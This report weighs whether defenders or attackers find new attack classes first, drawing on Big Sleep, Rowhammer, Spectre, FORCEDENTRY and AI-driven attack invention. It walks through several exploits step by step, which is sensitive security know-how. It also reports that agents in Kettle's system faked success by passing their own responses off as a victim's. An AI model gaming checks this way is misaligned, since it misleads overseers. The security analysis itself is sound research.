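On 15 July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another flaw in SQLite, catalogued as CVE-2025-6965. This time attackers already knew about it. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that its investigators had seen traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't tell which flaw they meant to use. The investigators passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw.

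Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writes that defenders got SQLite's developers to patch the flaw before the attackers could use it, and that a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. Google wouldn't say who the attackers were or what the clues looked like, so outsiders can't judge how close an attack was. If Google's account is right, attackers found this flaw before defenders did. Defenders knew there was something to look for because they had seen traces of the attackers' preparations, which gave the agent a very good hint that it wouldn't get from an attacker who leaves no traces.

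Big Sleep's totals have grown quickly since then. In August 2025 Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities the agent had found, including some in the video software FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* quotes a spokesperson saying that the agent found and reproduced each one without help, although a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. The 45 V8 vulnerabilities that Groß counted came from just six months of 2026.

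Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Chrome's developers now run Big Sleep and a second agent, CodeMender, on new code every 24 hours. In May 2026, this kept more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, out of the finished browser. Other agents search the rest of Chrome using a record of every known Chrome vulnerability and every past code change, so each old flaw can be a starting point for variant analysis. One flaw they found had been in the browser for more than 13 years. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, though these bugs came from many sources.

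Attackers can search the same way if they have the code. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes a 2026 investigation of code that intruders had stolen from a company. Mandiant, Google's security firm, ran its own AI agents on the code and confirmed more than 100 serious flaws in two days. This suggests that the thieves could have found such flaws too with a similar tool.

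### From a variant to a new class

Project Zero and Big Sleep show that defenders can find individual flaws before attackers do, sometimes before the software has any users. But variant analysis needs a first example, so it finds more flaws of a known class rather than new classes. In 1997, AI agents couldn't have discovered SQL injection by reading patches, because no patches for it existed yet.

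Supporters of the symmetry argument can reply that a series of small generalisations may lead to a new class of attack. For example, a narrow description of the cause of SQL injection would lead a defender from one vulnerable login form to others. A broader description, that programs shouldn't paste untrusted text into any command, also covers operating system commands. An even broader one, that systems shouldn't confuse data with instructions, would lead someone to ask whether a language model might treat text in an email as an instruction. A defender who asked this as soon as people began building applications on language models could have discovered prompt injection.

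Project Zero's researchers do generalise in this way. One of them found nine ways around a new security feature in Windows, and traced five of them to the way Windows gives special powers to accessibility programs. Another worked on memory locations, which programs randomise to make attacks harder, and had already found two ways to learn where a program keeps its data. In 2024, a team discussion about where else such leaks might occur led to a related technique that involves no memory error. A program that accepts someone's data, reorganises it and sends it back can reveal memory locations in the process. The researcher calls the idea "kind of intriguing and novel" on Project Zero's blog, but tested it only on an artificial example. It seems fair to call it a new technique, but Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors that the team helped to discover, are much better candidates for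 new classes. The team also showed how attackers could exploit Rowhammer, a hardware flaw that other researchers had discovered.

Each broader statement covers more code but makes it less clear what failure would look like. "This number can be −1" is easy to test, whereas "data may act as instructions" applies to nearly every program ever written, and someone has to decide what would count as a failure in each. Generalising is therefore a plausible way to find new classes, but it loses some of the advantages that make variant analysis easy for a language model. Big Sleep's record doesn't show whether AI can generalise in this way without a person choosing the direction.

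Another reply is that new classes matter less than they seem to, because attackers mostly reuse old ones. If 41% of the zero-days in one year were variants, thorough variant analysis would have closed a large share of the holes attackers were using. That would have helped protect the activists and journalists whom these attacks often target. It wouldn't have prevented 41% of the attacks, though, since some attackers would have found other flaws. Google saw something like this when browsers became harder to attack and some attackers moved to the code that handles incoming calls and messages.

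Defenders' success against old classes may also make new ones more attractive to attackers. Stone expects that attackers will have to find new types of flaw once zero-days are hard to come by. So the rarity of new classes in Google's reviews may only mean that attackers haven't needed them yet. Suppose an exploit from a familiar class costs $1 million to develop, while discovering a new class costs $10 million and each exploit from it then costs $500,000. The new class pays off only for an attacker who needs more than 20 exploits. If variant analysis raises the cost of a familiar exploit to $3 million, the new class pays for itself after four. Commercial spyware companies might reach that number quickly, because they sell to many governments. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues linked more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups.

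## Who found earlier attack classes first

If finding a new class of attack can be worth the effort, some attackers may already have done it. Five well-documented discoveries give some idea of who finds new classes first. Academics and Google researchers were the first known finders of two, Rowhammer and the pair of processor attacks called Spectre and Meltdown. IBM, the makers of a state spying program, and a company that sells spyware each knew of one of the other three before the public did.

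### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row about every 64 milliseconds. Reading anything in a row requires opening the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. This lets the program change data that it never accessed and may not have permission to access.

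Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, tested 129 memory modules on special circuit boards inside a heated chamber. They found that repeatedly reading one part of memory could flip bits in another part in 110 of the modules, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 reads could cause an error. They thought a malicious program could use the effect to break into other programs' memory, but left that for future research.

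Seaborn and Dullien (2015) developed two working rowhammer attacks and described them on Project Zero's blog in March 2015. In one of them, an ordinary program fills most of the memory with page tables, the lists that record which parts of the memory each program may use. It then accesses one row of memory over and over until a bit flips in one of these tables. The altered entry has a good chance of pointing to another of the program's own page tables, which the program can then rewrite to give itself access to all of the memory. Bits flipped in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested.

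Engineers had seen the effect earlier. Intel filed several patent applications about "row hammer" in 2012, and a new memory standard already included protections by the time of the 2015 attacks. Seaborn and Dullien suspect that manufacturers had thought of it only as a reliability problem. Most people still did after the 2014 paper because the bit flips seemed too random to exploit, according to Black Hat's *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015). But a 2003 paper had already explained how random memory errors could help a program escape its sandbox.

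This is a problem for premise 3 of the symmetry argument, which relies partly on defenders' inside knowledge. The manufacturers had the designs and test equipment, and they knew of the fault about two years before anyone publicly described it as an attack. But they apparently didn't ask what somebody could do with it on purpose. Defenders could now cheaply ask an AI model that question about every reliability problem they know of, but they would have to think of doing it.

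No Rowhammer attack on a real victim seems to be publicly known. That is only moderately reassuring, because a bit flipped by an attacker looks just like one flipped by accident. Seaborn and Dullien could detect aggressive hammering from its unusual pattern of memory accesses, but didn't know how often such a detector would raise false alarms.

### Spectre and Meltdown

A processor may have to wait hundreds of cycles for a value from main memory. Instead of waiting, it guesses what the program will do next and carries on, and if the guess was wrong, it throws the results away. People had assumed that these discarded steps couldn't affect security. But they leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, give this example of code that an attacker can exploit:

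`if (x < array1_size) y = array2[array1[x] * 256];`

The first half checks that *x* is within the permitted range, and the attack gets round the check as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with permitted values of *x*, so that the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies an *x* that is too large, at a moment when the processor has to fetch `array1_size` from main memory.
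3. While it waits, the processor guesses that the check will succeed. It reads a secret byte from beyond the end of the first array, and uses that byte to choose which part of the second array to load.
4. The processor discovers its mistake and discards *y*, but the part of the second array that it loaded stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long each part of the second array takes to read. The fast one reveals the secret byte.

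Meltdown uses the same cache trick, but to read the operating system's data. Some processors fetched this data slightly before they enforced the rule against reading it. Spectre worked on chips from Intel, AMD and ARM, so it easily passes the test of working on independently designed systems. The two attacks are closely related, but the main patch for Meltdown doesn't stop Spectre, which is a reason to count them as separate classes.

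Jann Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, reported the flaws to the three chip companies on 1 June 2017, and the public learned of them seven months later (Horn, 2018). By then, ten other researchers named by Horn had also reported them. Kocher and colleagues heard about Project Zero's overlapping work only after submitting their own. So several groups found this new kind of attack within months of one another, although vulnerable processors had been on sale for years.

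The two groups had some of the same clues, since researchers had already published ways to extract secrets by timing the cache and had shown that one program could influence the guesses a processor makes when running another. This fits the idea that many people will complete a discovery once most of it is public. An intelligence agency whose staff read the same papers therefore had a fair chance of making the discovery at about the same time or earlier.

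There has been very little sign of malicious use of Spectre since. Voisin (2021), in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"*, analysed a working exploit uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware. The exploit could read the Linux file that stores user account details. SecurityWeek reported that it came from CANVAS, a commercial security-testing product, and The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

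Researchers have kept finding variants, though. VUSec, a group in Amsterdam, combined two flaws from 2018 to steal other customers' cryptographic data on Google Cloud within hours. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon*, published in August 2026, showed that the attack also works on commercial RISC-V chips, which many people had thought too simple to be vulnerable. A team at MIT presented an attack called TONTOU the same month. According to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026), it reads the operating system's memory with 91.97% accuracy on a machine with all the modern protections against one main type of Spectre. Intel says in *TONTOU* (2026) that the attack is related to problems its guidance already covers, and that the company has not observed a real-world attack on its processors.

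Defenders were therefore first to publish the idea and prove it, but more than eight years later they still haven't eliminated this class of attack. Attackers apparently have hardly tried to use it in that time. One likely reason is that an attacker usually has to be running a program on the victim's machine already, and by then often has easier options. This may explain the absence of known attacks better than the defenders' early discovery does.

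### Differential cryptanalysis

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the US government's standard cipher from 1977. IBM had developed it with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), and published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), explaining that the undisclosed design choices made the cipher stronger.

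The method it was guarding against, differential cryptanalysis, starts with two messages that differ in a known way. A cipher like DES repeatedly mixes a secret key into the message, which makes it very hard to follow a single message through the cipher. But the difference between two messages is easier to follow. If ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing a 1 wherever they differ, then for messages *a* and *b* and a key *k*,

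(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out of the difference between the two messages. DES then scrambles each message with substitution tables, which make the difference less predictable but not completely random. In one table, a certain input difference produces the same output difference for eight of the 32 possible input pairs, when an even spread would give two. An attacker follows the most likely differences through all 16 rounds of the cipher, looks for encrypted pairs that match the prediction, and uses them to work out parts of the key.

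IBM's team knew about this method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They chose the cipher's tables to make the attack as hard as possible, and the best version that academics later published needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced America's lead in cryptography.

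Bert den Boer published parts of the idea in 1988, in an attack on the four-round cipher FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT had proposed. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, presented it as a new type of attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. The method therefore stayed secret for about 16 years.

Whether defenders were first depends on the cipher. DES protected its users against an attack they had never heard of. NTT's designers had no warning of the attack, and other countries may have relied on ciphers that the NSA could attack this way. Coppersmith doesn't say whether the NSA ever did.

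The designers working in secret didn't know everything, or at least didn't use everything they knew. In the early 1990s, Mitsuru Matsui developed a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text and doesn't require the attacker to choose the messages. One of IBM's design rules happened to help against it. A stronger rule would have helped more, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team hadn't used it.

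### Flame's forged update

Flame was a spying program that infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread disguised as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. The Washington Post attributed it to the United States and Israel. Experts discovered it in May 2012, after it had been active for at least two years.

To sign a file, a company usually signs a short fingerprint of it, calculated by a program called a hash function. If two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Chinese researchers found such pairs for the hash function MD5 in 2004. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens and colleagues later made the attack much more useful by starting with two different texts of their choice and adding calculated data to each until the fingerprints matched. Flame's makers used the same method to get a Microsoft licensing service to sign a harmless-looking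 certificate, then transferred the signature to a certificate that let them sign software.

Stevens expected Flame to have used the method his team published in June 2009, but it had used a different one. CWI, where Stevens worked, quoted him as saying that the new variant needed "world-class cryptanalysis". eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* reports his inference that the variant's development may have begun before his team's method was public.

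Fillinger and Stevens later took a less flattering view of Flame's attack in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, seeing clear expertise but "no indications at all of superior techniques". They estimated that each forgery attempt took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560. That is roughly 27 times the computation the published method needed.

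So Flame is evidence that a state could independently develop a variant of a public attack and keep it secret for years, but not that the state had discovered a new class. Microsoft had known about MD5's weaknesses and had been replacing it since at least 2008, but had overlooked the licensing service. Replacing MD5 everywhere would have stopped the secret variant too.

### FORCEDENTRY's computer inside an image

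FORCEDENTRY, the iPhone attack that impressed Stone, stayed secret for less time. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found it on the phone of a Saudi activist and described it in *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021). They attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, and believed its customers had been using it since at least February 2021. Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix six days later.

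Beer and Groß (2021) explain how the attack built its small computer. NSO had found an ordinary overflow in the code that decodes JBIG2, an old image format for scanned documents. An attacker who has corrupted a program's memory usually has to calculate where to write next. In a web browser, JavaScript can do this. JBIG2 has no programming language, but it can combine black and white pixels using simple logical operations, such as AND and XOR. The overflow made these operations work on memory outside the picture. Two of them together make a NAND gate, and enough NAND gates can perform any calculation.

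People had understood overflows and logic gates for decades, and the source code of the JBIG2 decoder was freely available, but combining them was new. Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO developed the attack to get past BlastDoor, a protection that Apple had added to its messaging app after an earlier NSO exploit. That would fit Stone's expectation that attackers innovate when their old methods stop working. But the trick doesn't seem to have started a family of attacks. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Google Project Zero, 2025) recounts its author's guess that NSO's next image-based attack would contain another such computer, and says the guess was "completely wrong".

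### Publishing and hiding

| Discovery | Kind of novelty | First known finder | When it became public | First known malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | New class | Academics and Intel researchers, by 2014 | 2014 | None known |
| Spectre and Meltdown | New classes | Project Zero and academics, 2017 | January 2018 | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | New class | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | Unknown |
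| Flame's MD5 attack | Variant | Probably a state, by 2010 | 2012 | By 2010 |
| FORCEDENTRY | New technique | NSO Group, by February 2021 | September 2021 | By February 2021 |

A plausible hypothesis is that defenders find new attack classes first when the discovery takes laboratory work and makes a good publication, while secret organisations get there first if the attack is immediately useful and easy to hide. An academic can build a career on Rowhammer even if no criminal would use it. NSO's customers want something that works on the latest iPhone, and they will pay for it only while it stays secret.

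Five cases are far too few to establish this, especially since they are all famous. SQL injection fits the hypothesis badly, because it took no laboratory and anyone could have used it immediately, yet Forristal published it. Intelligence agencies also have laboratories, and could hide an attack like Spectre at least as easily as IBM hid differential cryptanalysis. The pattern may exist mostly because academics publish what they find and agencies don't.

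If the hypothesis is right, giving both sides the same AI might not change the pattern much, because academics would find more attacks worth publishing and spyware companies would find more worth keeping secret. Defenders would gain most from using AI to search where attackers have the strongest reasons to look, such as the parts of a phone that handle messages from strangers, even when the results would not make an interesting paper.

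None of the five is a clear case of attackers discovering a whole new class and using it before defenders knew about it. Flame and FORCEDENTRY had real victims but were less novel, and nobody has shown that the NSA attacked anyone with differential cryptanalysis. This mildly supports the symmetry argument.

### Secrets that nobody has lost

This record's main limitation is that it omits any class that attackers found and kept secret. Suppose historians know of ten classes, and defenders found eight of them first. If attackers have kept five others secret, the defenders' true share is eight out of 15, or 53% instead of 80%. Some of the eight may also be wrongly credited to defenders. Anyone who relied on published papers in 1991 would have credited academics with differential cryptanalysis, which IBM had known about for 17 years. For the classes now on record, the count of defender firsts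 is therefore an upper bound, because new evidence of earlier secret discoveries can only lower it. The record may stay incomplete even after defenders detect an attack. Citizen Lab detected the NSO exploit that preceded FORCEDENTRY, but to its knowledge nobody has publicly identified the flaw behind it.

Declassified and leaked material slightly changes the record of who found attack classes first. Coppersmith's account credits IBM, rather than academics, with finding one class first. In 2016 and 2017, an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Schneier on Security's *NSA Morale* (2018) describes these leaks as even more damaging to the agency than Edward Snowden's. The most famous of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a buffer overflow in Windows, one of the oldest classes of attack. That suggests the agency didn't need new classes for much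 of its work. But a leak contains only what the thief could reach, and an agency would probably guard an unknown class more closely than an ordinary exploit.

Official denials are harder to assess. After Spectre and Meltdown became public, Rob Joyce, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, said that the NSA had neither known about them nor exploited them. He said there were "No lawyerly caveats" in this answer (Defense One, 2018). Joyce had run the agency's offensive hacking division until a year earlier (Tom's Guide, *NSA Didn't Know of Meltdown, Spectre, Trump Cyber Czar Says*), so he was in a good position to know, but he also had an obvious reason to deny it even if the NSA had known. Intel told Congress that it had no indication of malicious use before the announcement (Digital Trends), but reading memory through the cache can leave no trace for Intel to find.

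IBM officially disclosed its secret after 20 years, when academics had already published the method and there was little left to protect. If agencies take about as long, an attack class that one of them discovered with AI in 2026 might not appear in the public record until the 2040s.

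## Whether AI has invented new attack classes

Some people who use AI to search for new attacks publish what they find. Kettle has published the fullest account. He built the HTTP Terminator, a system designed to invent attacks on web servers, ran it against real websites, and released the results and source code in August 2026. The system started from a class of attack he had already studied for four years. Most of its discoveries belong to that class, but one or two may go beyond it.

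### Request smuggling

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange requests and responses. Many websites have a front-end server that receives everyone's requests and passes them to a back-end server. Under an older version of HTTP, the front-end server often sends different visitors' requests back to back over one connection, so the two servers must agree on where each request ends.

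Suppose an attacker sends 100 characters that the front-end reads as a single request, but the back-end ends the request after 60 and treats the other 40 as the start of the next request, which belongs to another visitor. This is request smuggling, which Kettle also calls an HTTP desync attack. In the worst cases, the website starts sending responses to the wrong visitors, and the attacker receives a stranger's page, sometimes with the credentials that keep the stranger logged in.

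A "trigger" is a feature of a request that makes the two servers interpret it differently. New triggers are mostly new ways to carry out a known class of attack. Kettle's definition of novel research also covers new patterns that many triggers share, new ways of exploiting the difference, and new classes of desync. He counts an idea as proven only when it works on someone else's live website.

### Four stages

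The HTTP Terminator follows Kettle's own research method, which has four stages:

1. **Ideation.** A language model proposes possible attacks.
2. **Evaluation.** A conventional program tries each one on real websites whose owners have authorised testing, and records which ones work.
3. **Weaponization.** AI agents try to turn a working trigger into proof of real harm.
4. **Cascade.** Each discovery becomes the starting point for further ideas.

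Before building the first stage, Kettle wanted to know whether a model could come up with an original technique. He had invented one and never published it, so no model could have read about it. The technique detects whether a front-end server rewrites part of a request before passing it on, which an outsider can't see directly. Almost all servers reject a header, a line of information at the top of a request, if it exceeds a certain length. Suppose a website accepts headers of up to 64,040 characters, but the limit falls to 64,030 when the tester replaces two of the characters with unusual ones. The front-end must be adding ten characters when it rewrites those two.

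| Models | What Kettle gave them | How often they found the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Best available at the time | A plain question | 0% |
| Best available at the time | A narrower question that ruled out an easy answer | 5% |
| Best available at the time | A related idea as inspiration | 0% |
| Newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol | The same related idea | 30% |

The related idea was the trick that had led Kettle to the technique. It compares a server's response times for a name just over the permitted length and one just within it. The older models' responses focused too much on the timing and left out the more useful point, that a length limit can reveal something hidden. Kettle concluded that every extra sentence in a prompt risks narrowing the range of ideas a model produces.

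Kettle doesn't say how many attempts each percentage is based on. If it was 20, the drop from 5% to 0% could easily be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 5% fails 20 times in a row 36% of the time. Luck would be a much less likely explanation for the rise to 30%.

The test was still easier than real invention because Kettle knew that the problem had a solution, which easy answer to rule out, and what the right answer looked like. Someone searching for an unknown attack class knows none of this.

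### From 138 specifications to 700 vulnerable websites

Kettle's first attempt to generate attacks in bulk failed. He asked a model for requests that would expose faults in web servers, told it to use only novel techniques, and avoided words such as "smuggling" that might lead it back to existing work. Many of the results looked as if they came straight from his own papers. The best ones were old but obscure, and he warns that a newcomer to the field might have taken them for original. A claim that AI has invented an attack is therefore more credible if someone who knows the earlier research has checked it.

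The solution was to give the model different starting material each time. Kettle took 138 public specifications for how web and email systems should behave, and the system cut them into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model had to propose one to five attacks inspired by each fragment, which left 30,000 candidates after the system removed duplicates. This comes close to testing whether varied starting material helps a search for new attacks. It seems to help a great deal, although Kettle didn't compare it with adding a second model.

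The system tried these candidates on 30,000 websites and found about 700 vulnerable targets. The trigger that compromised the most targets came from a line about a label that servers put on certain responses. Kettle writes that he would never have paid that line much attention, because the label has no purpose in a request, but the model proposed putting it in one. The exact attack it suggested didn't work on any website, but a simpler version worked on several kinds of server and exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's.

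Much of this success came from examining sentences that an expert would skip. Experts pass over thousands of dull sentences because they expect them to lead nowhere, and they are usually right. A model can examine every one, as long as something else can sort the few good ideas from the many bad ones.

### Why the evaluator mattered most

Kettle considers the evaluation strategy the most important part of a system like this. Trying 30,000 attacks on 30,000 websites means 900 million combinations. A test that gave a false alarm once in a million tries would still produce 900 false alarms, more than the number of vulnerable websites.

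A very strict test would have found only what Kettle expected, so his evaluator counts any change in the response to an ordinary request. It starts with a request that always gets the same response, sends a candidate attack over a separate connection, and checks whether that response changes. It can therefore detect kinds of interference that have no name yet. A second phase then checks whether the result fits a known class.

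The evaluator could detect new kinds of attack only if they changed the response that someone else received. It would have missed SQL injection, for example, because logging in as Alice doesn't affect anyone else's response. Kettle discovered this limitation by accident, when a bug in his code garbled one of the system's attacks and the garbled version made an investment website leak part of its memory. The evaluator detected the leak only because it also happened to change the response code at random. Kettle realised that the system had been causing other dangerous faults without detecting them, so he added a second detector for unusual responses.

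Another bug broke every request of one particular type, so the evaluator wrongly rejected a whole family of the system's own attacks. Kettle came across one of these attacks while investigating something else and mentioned it to two collaborators, who used it to break into a company's login server. He then wondered why the HTTP Terminator hadn't found that server first, and discovered the bug. Fixing it revealed many attacks that the system had invented months earlier. One worked on most of a bank's public infrastructure and accidentally captured a long-lived access key.

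The evaluator also has to reject false claims of success from the AI whose work it judges. In the weaponization stage, even the strongest models made beginners' mistakes about request smuggling, such as treating normal server behaviour as a vulnerability. Some agents passed the success check without succeeding, by presenting the response to their own attack as one a victim had received. Kettle moved the check into code that the agents couldn't alter and closed the loopholes one by one until the system produced no false positives.

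The system also had to work slowly, sending each website less than one request per second to avoid disrupting it. At that rate, the billion combinations it could eventually try would take more than 30 years per website. Anyone testing a private copy of the server software would avoid this limit.

Kettle advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose topics where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult. Attackers can follow the same advice. If defenders' AI mostly finds attacks that a program can recognise, attackers have more reason to look for attacks that only someone who knows the business would notice, such as a payment that the wrong employee approved.

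### Response forking

The second detector soon flagged a website that answered a single request with two different responses. Kettle calls this response forking. He describes it as effectively a new class of desync because, unlike ordinary request smuggling, it doesn't depend on a disagreement about length. In theory, it could send visitors the wrong responses.

It didn't do so on that website. Kettle extended the detector to look for an exploitable case but found a different flaw, a zero-day in the widely used Apache Traffic Server, which its developers have since patched. Response forking is therefore real, but it has no proven attack. The HTTP Terminator produced the request that caused the forking, but Kettle wrote the detector, examined the result by hand and worked out why it might matter.

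### Shared-Parser Confusion

The strongest candidate for a new class came from the cascade. Kettle gave a model the evidence for each discovery and the fragment that had inspired it, then asked the model to explain what had happened and whether the explanation had consequences beyond request smuggling. The model made useful small connections, but even with heavy prompting it struggled with larger ones that Kettle could see. Its new triggers led to only a few minor findings.

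The model did better with the misplaced response label. It identified that the rule about the label was written for responses, and that a server using the same code to read requests and responses would mistakenly apply it to requests. In some runs, it also produced the broader idea that a request could exploit any feature meant for responses. Kettle named this idea Shared-Parser Confusion. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of incoming text.

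The idea gives attackers another target, the code that a front-end server uses to read responses. That code normally handles responses only from a trusted back-end, so its developers may not have protected it against hostile input. The idea also explained some strange behaviour that Kettle had seen before, such as servers acting on cookie instructions that should appear only in responses.

Whether this is a new class depends on how much it can do outside request smuggling. The same mistake appears in servers from different makers, so it passes the test of working on systems that share no code. The other test is whether a complete fix for the known class would stop it. Kettle's fix for request smuggling is a newer version of HTTP between the front-end and the back-end. That should stop the attacks he demonstrated, but servers could still handle requests using rules meant for responses. The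 proven damage so far comes from request smuggling, but the case for a separate class will be strong if someone uses the mistake to cause serious harm another way.

There is also a partial precedent in the researcher Orange Tsai's attack on the Apache web server, the closest earlier work Kettle could find, though Tsai didn't generalise it to other servers. *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), PortSwigger's summary of the project, calls Shared-Parser Confusion "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". The full paper's more cautious phrase, "novel attack concept", fits the evidence better.

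### What the system did alone

| Discovery | What the system did | What Kettle did during the search | Proven on live websites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many new triggers | Invented and tested them | Little, once the system was running | Yes |
| One new pattern | Invented it | Fixed the bug that had hidden it | Yes |
| One new way to exploit a desync | Invented and tested it | Chose the problem | Yes |
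| Response forking | Caused it | Detected and interpreted it | Behaviour seen, no working attack |
| Shared-Parser Confusion | Proposed it in some runs | Recognised its importance and validated it | Partly, through request smuggling |

Kettle lists the first three as autonomous. That is fair for the triggers and for the new way to exploit a desync. The new method was the only one of 16 ideas to survive automatic testing, and it made a known attack far more reliable by removing a timing problem. It is less clear that the pattern was found autonomously, since the system would have kept rejecting it if a person hadn't become suspicious. Kettle says neither he nor the system would have discovered Shared-Parser Confusion alone.

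He also judged the novelty of the results himself. PortSwigger argues in its summary that he knows the field well enough to notice if the system presented public knowledge as new. This is a good reason to trust him on published work, but a spy agency or a criminal may have had the same idea earlier. PortSwigger also has a commercial interest, since it sells security-testing software and Kettle's research helped shape its AI product, Burp AT (Hughes, 2026, *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*). The Apache patch confirms that at least one of the flaws was real, but it isn't evidence that the ideas were new.

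Reactions from outside the company were favourable but measured. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026), a newsletter from a company that teaches web hacking, says the HTTP research is good and the method is the bigger lesson. Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), an introduction to an interview with Kettle, accepts that the research is novel but warns listeners not to expect the same results from a single prompt.

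PentesterLab also describes work by the security firm elttam, which found six ways to run code through an AI tool called Flowise. Its researchers found models much more useful for exploring variants, once a person had chosen a promising direction, than for finding subtle flaws unaided. Similarly, Kettle could leave the system to find triggers, but an expert had to notice the most important idea.

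### Attacks on ciphers

In two examples from cryptography, the people involved knew much less about the subject. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its model Mythos Preview developed. Developing each one cost about $100,000 in computing at the company's list prices.

The first was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that should remain secure against quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Mythos found, developed and checked a better attack in about 60 hours, by discovering a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but not that anyone could find one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack,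 and nobody was using HAWK yet. The person overseeing Mythos had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The second attack breaks a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with seven rounds instead of ten. It runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack but is still impractical, because the victim would have to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 messages chosen by the attacker. At first the model kept concluding that there was nothing left to find. A researcher told it several times to aim for a publishable result, and it found the central idea after three days.

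Neither attack belongs to a new class. The AES result improves a known family of attacks. In the Cryptography Engineering post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the HAWK attack involves no fundamentally new mathematics and applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green thinks AI excels at this kind of work. The HTTP Terminator did something similar with dull sentences in specifications.

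The HAWK result was also easier to check than the AES result, because anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened test version and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack can't be run, so two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea the model had developed in a week. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing convincing false results than at producing real ones.

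### The weaknesses announced in December

More serious discoveries followed in the autumn. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret.

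Official descriptions differ in tone. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three American agencies, including the NSA, said on 2 December that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a notice that the NSA issued alone on the same day, which called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if an attack needs resources that only a few governments have. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

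Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the weakness affects a version of elliptic curve cryptography, which secures web browsing, banking and cryptocurrencies. Some of the newspaper's sources said the attack was not just theoretical and didn't require a quantum computer. One said it seemed to affect only a weaker version. The newspaper couldn't determine how severe the weakness was.

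Too little information is public to tell whether this is a new class of attack. A method that works only on elliptic curves with some unusual property might just extend earlier attacks on weak curves. One that works on elliptic curves in general, or on encryption that relies on different mathematics, would be a much stronger candidate. The public information also doesn't show how much of the work the models did. The statement credits researchers who were testing models, which could mean anything from a single prompt to months of collaboration.

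Slashdot, citing the newspaper, says Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI "largely replicated it" in November. If OpenAI's researchers didn't know about Anthropic's result, then two companies using different models found the same deep flaw within weeks, and a foreign laboratory with a comparable model could well find it too. If they had heard that there was something to find, that was a very good hint, and the overlap is much weaker evidence that others could rediscover the flaw. The joint statement's word "separately" suggests that they didn't know, but doesn't settle it.

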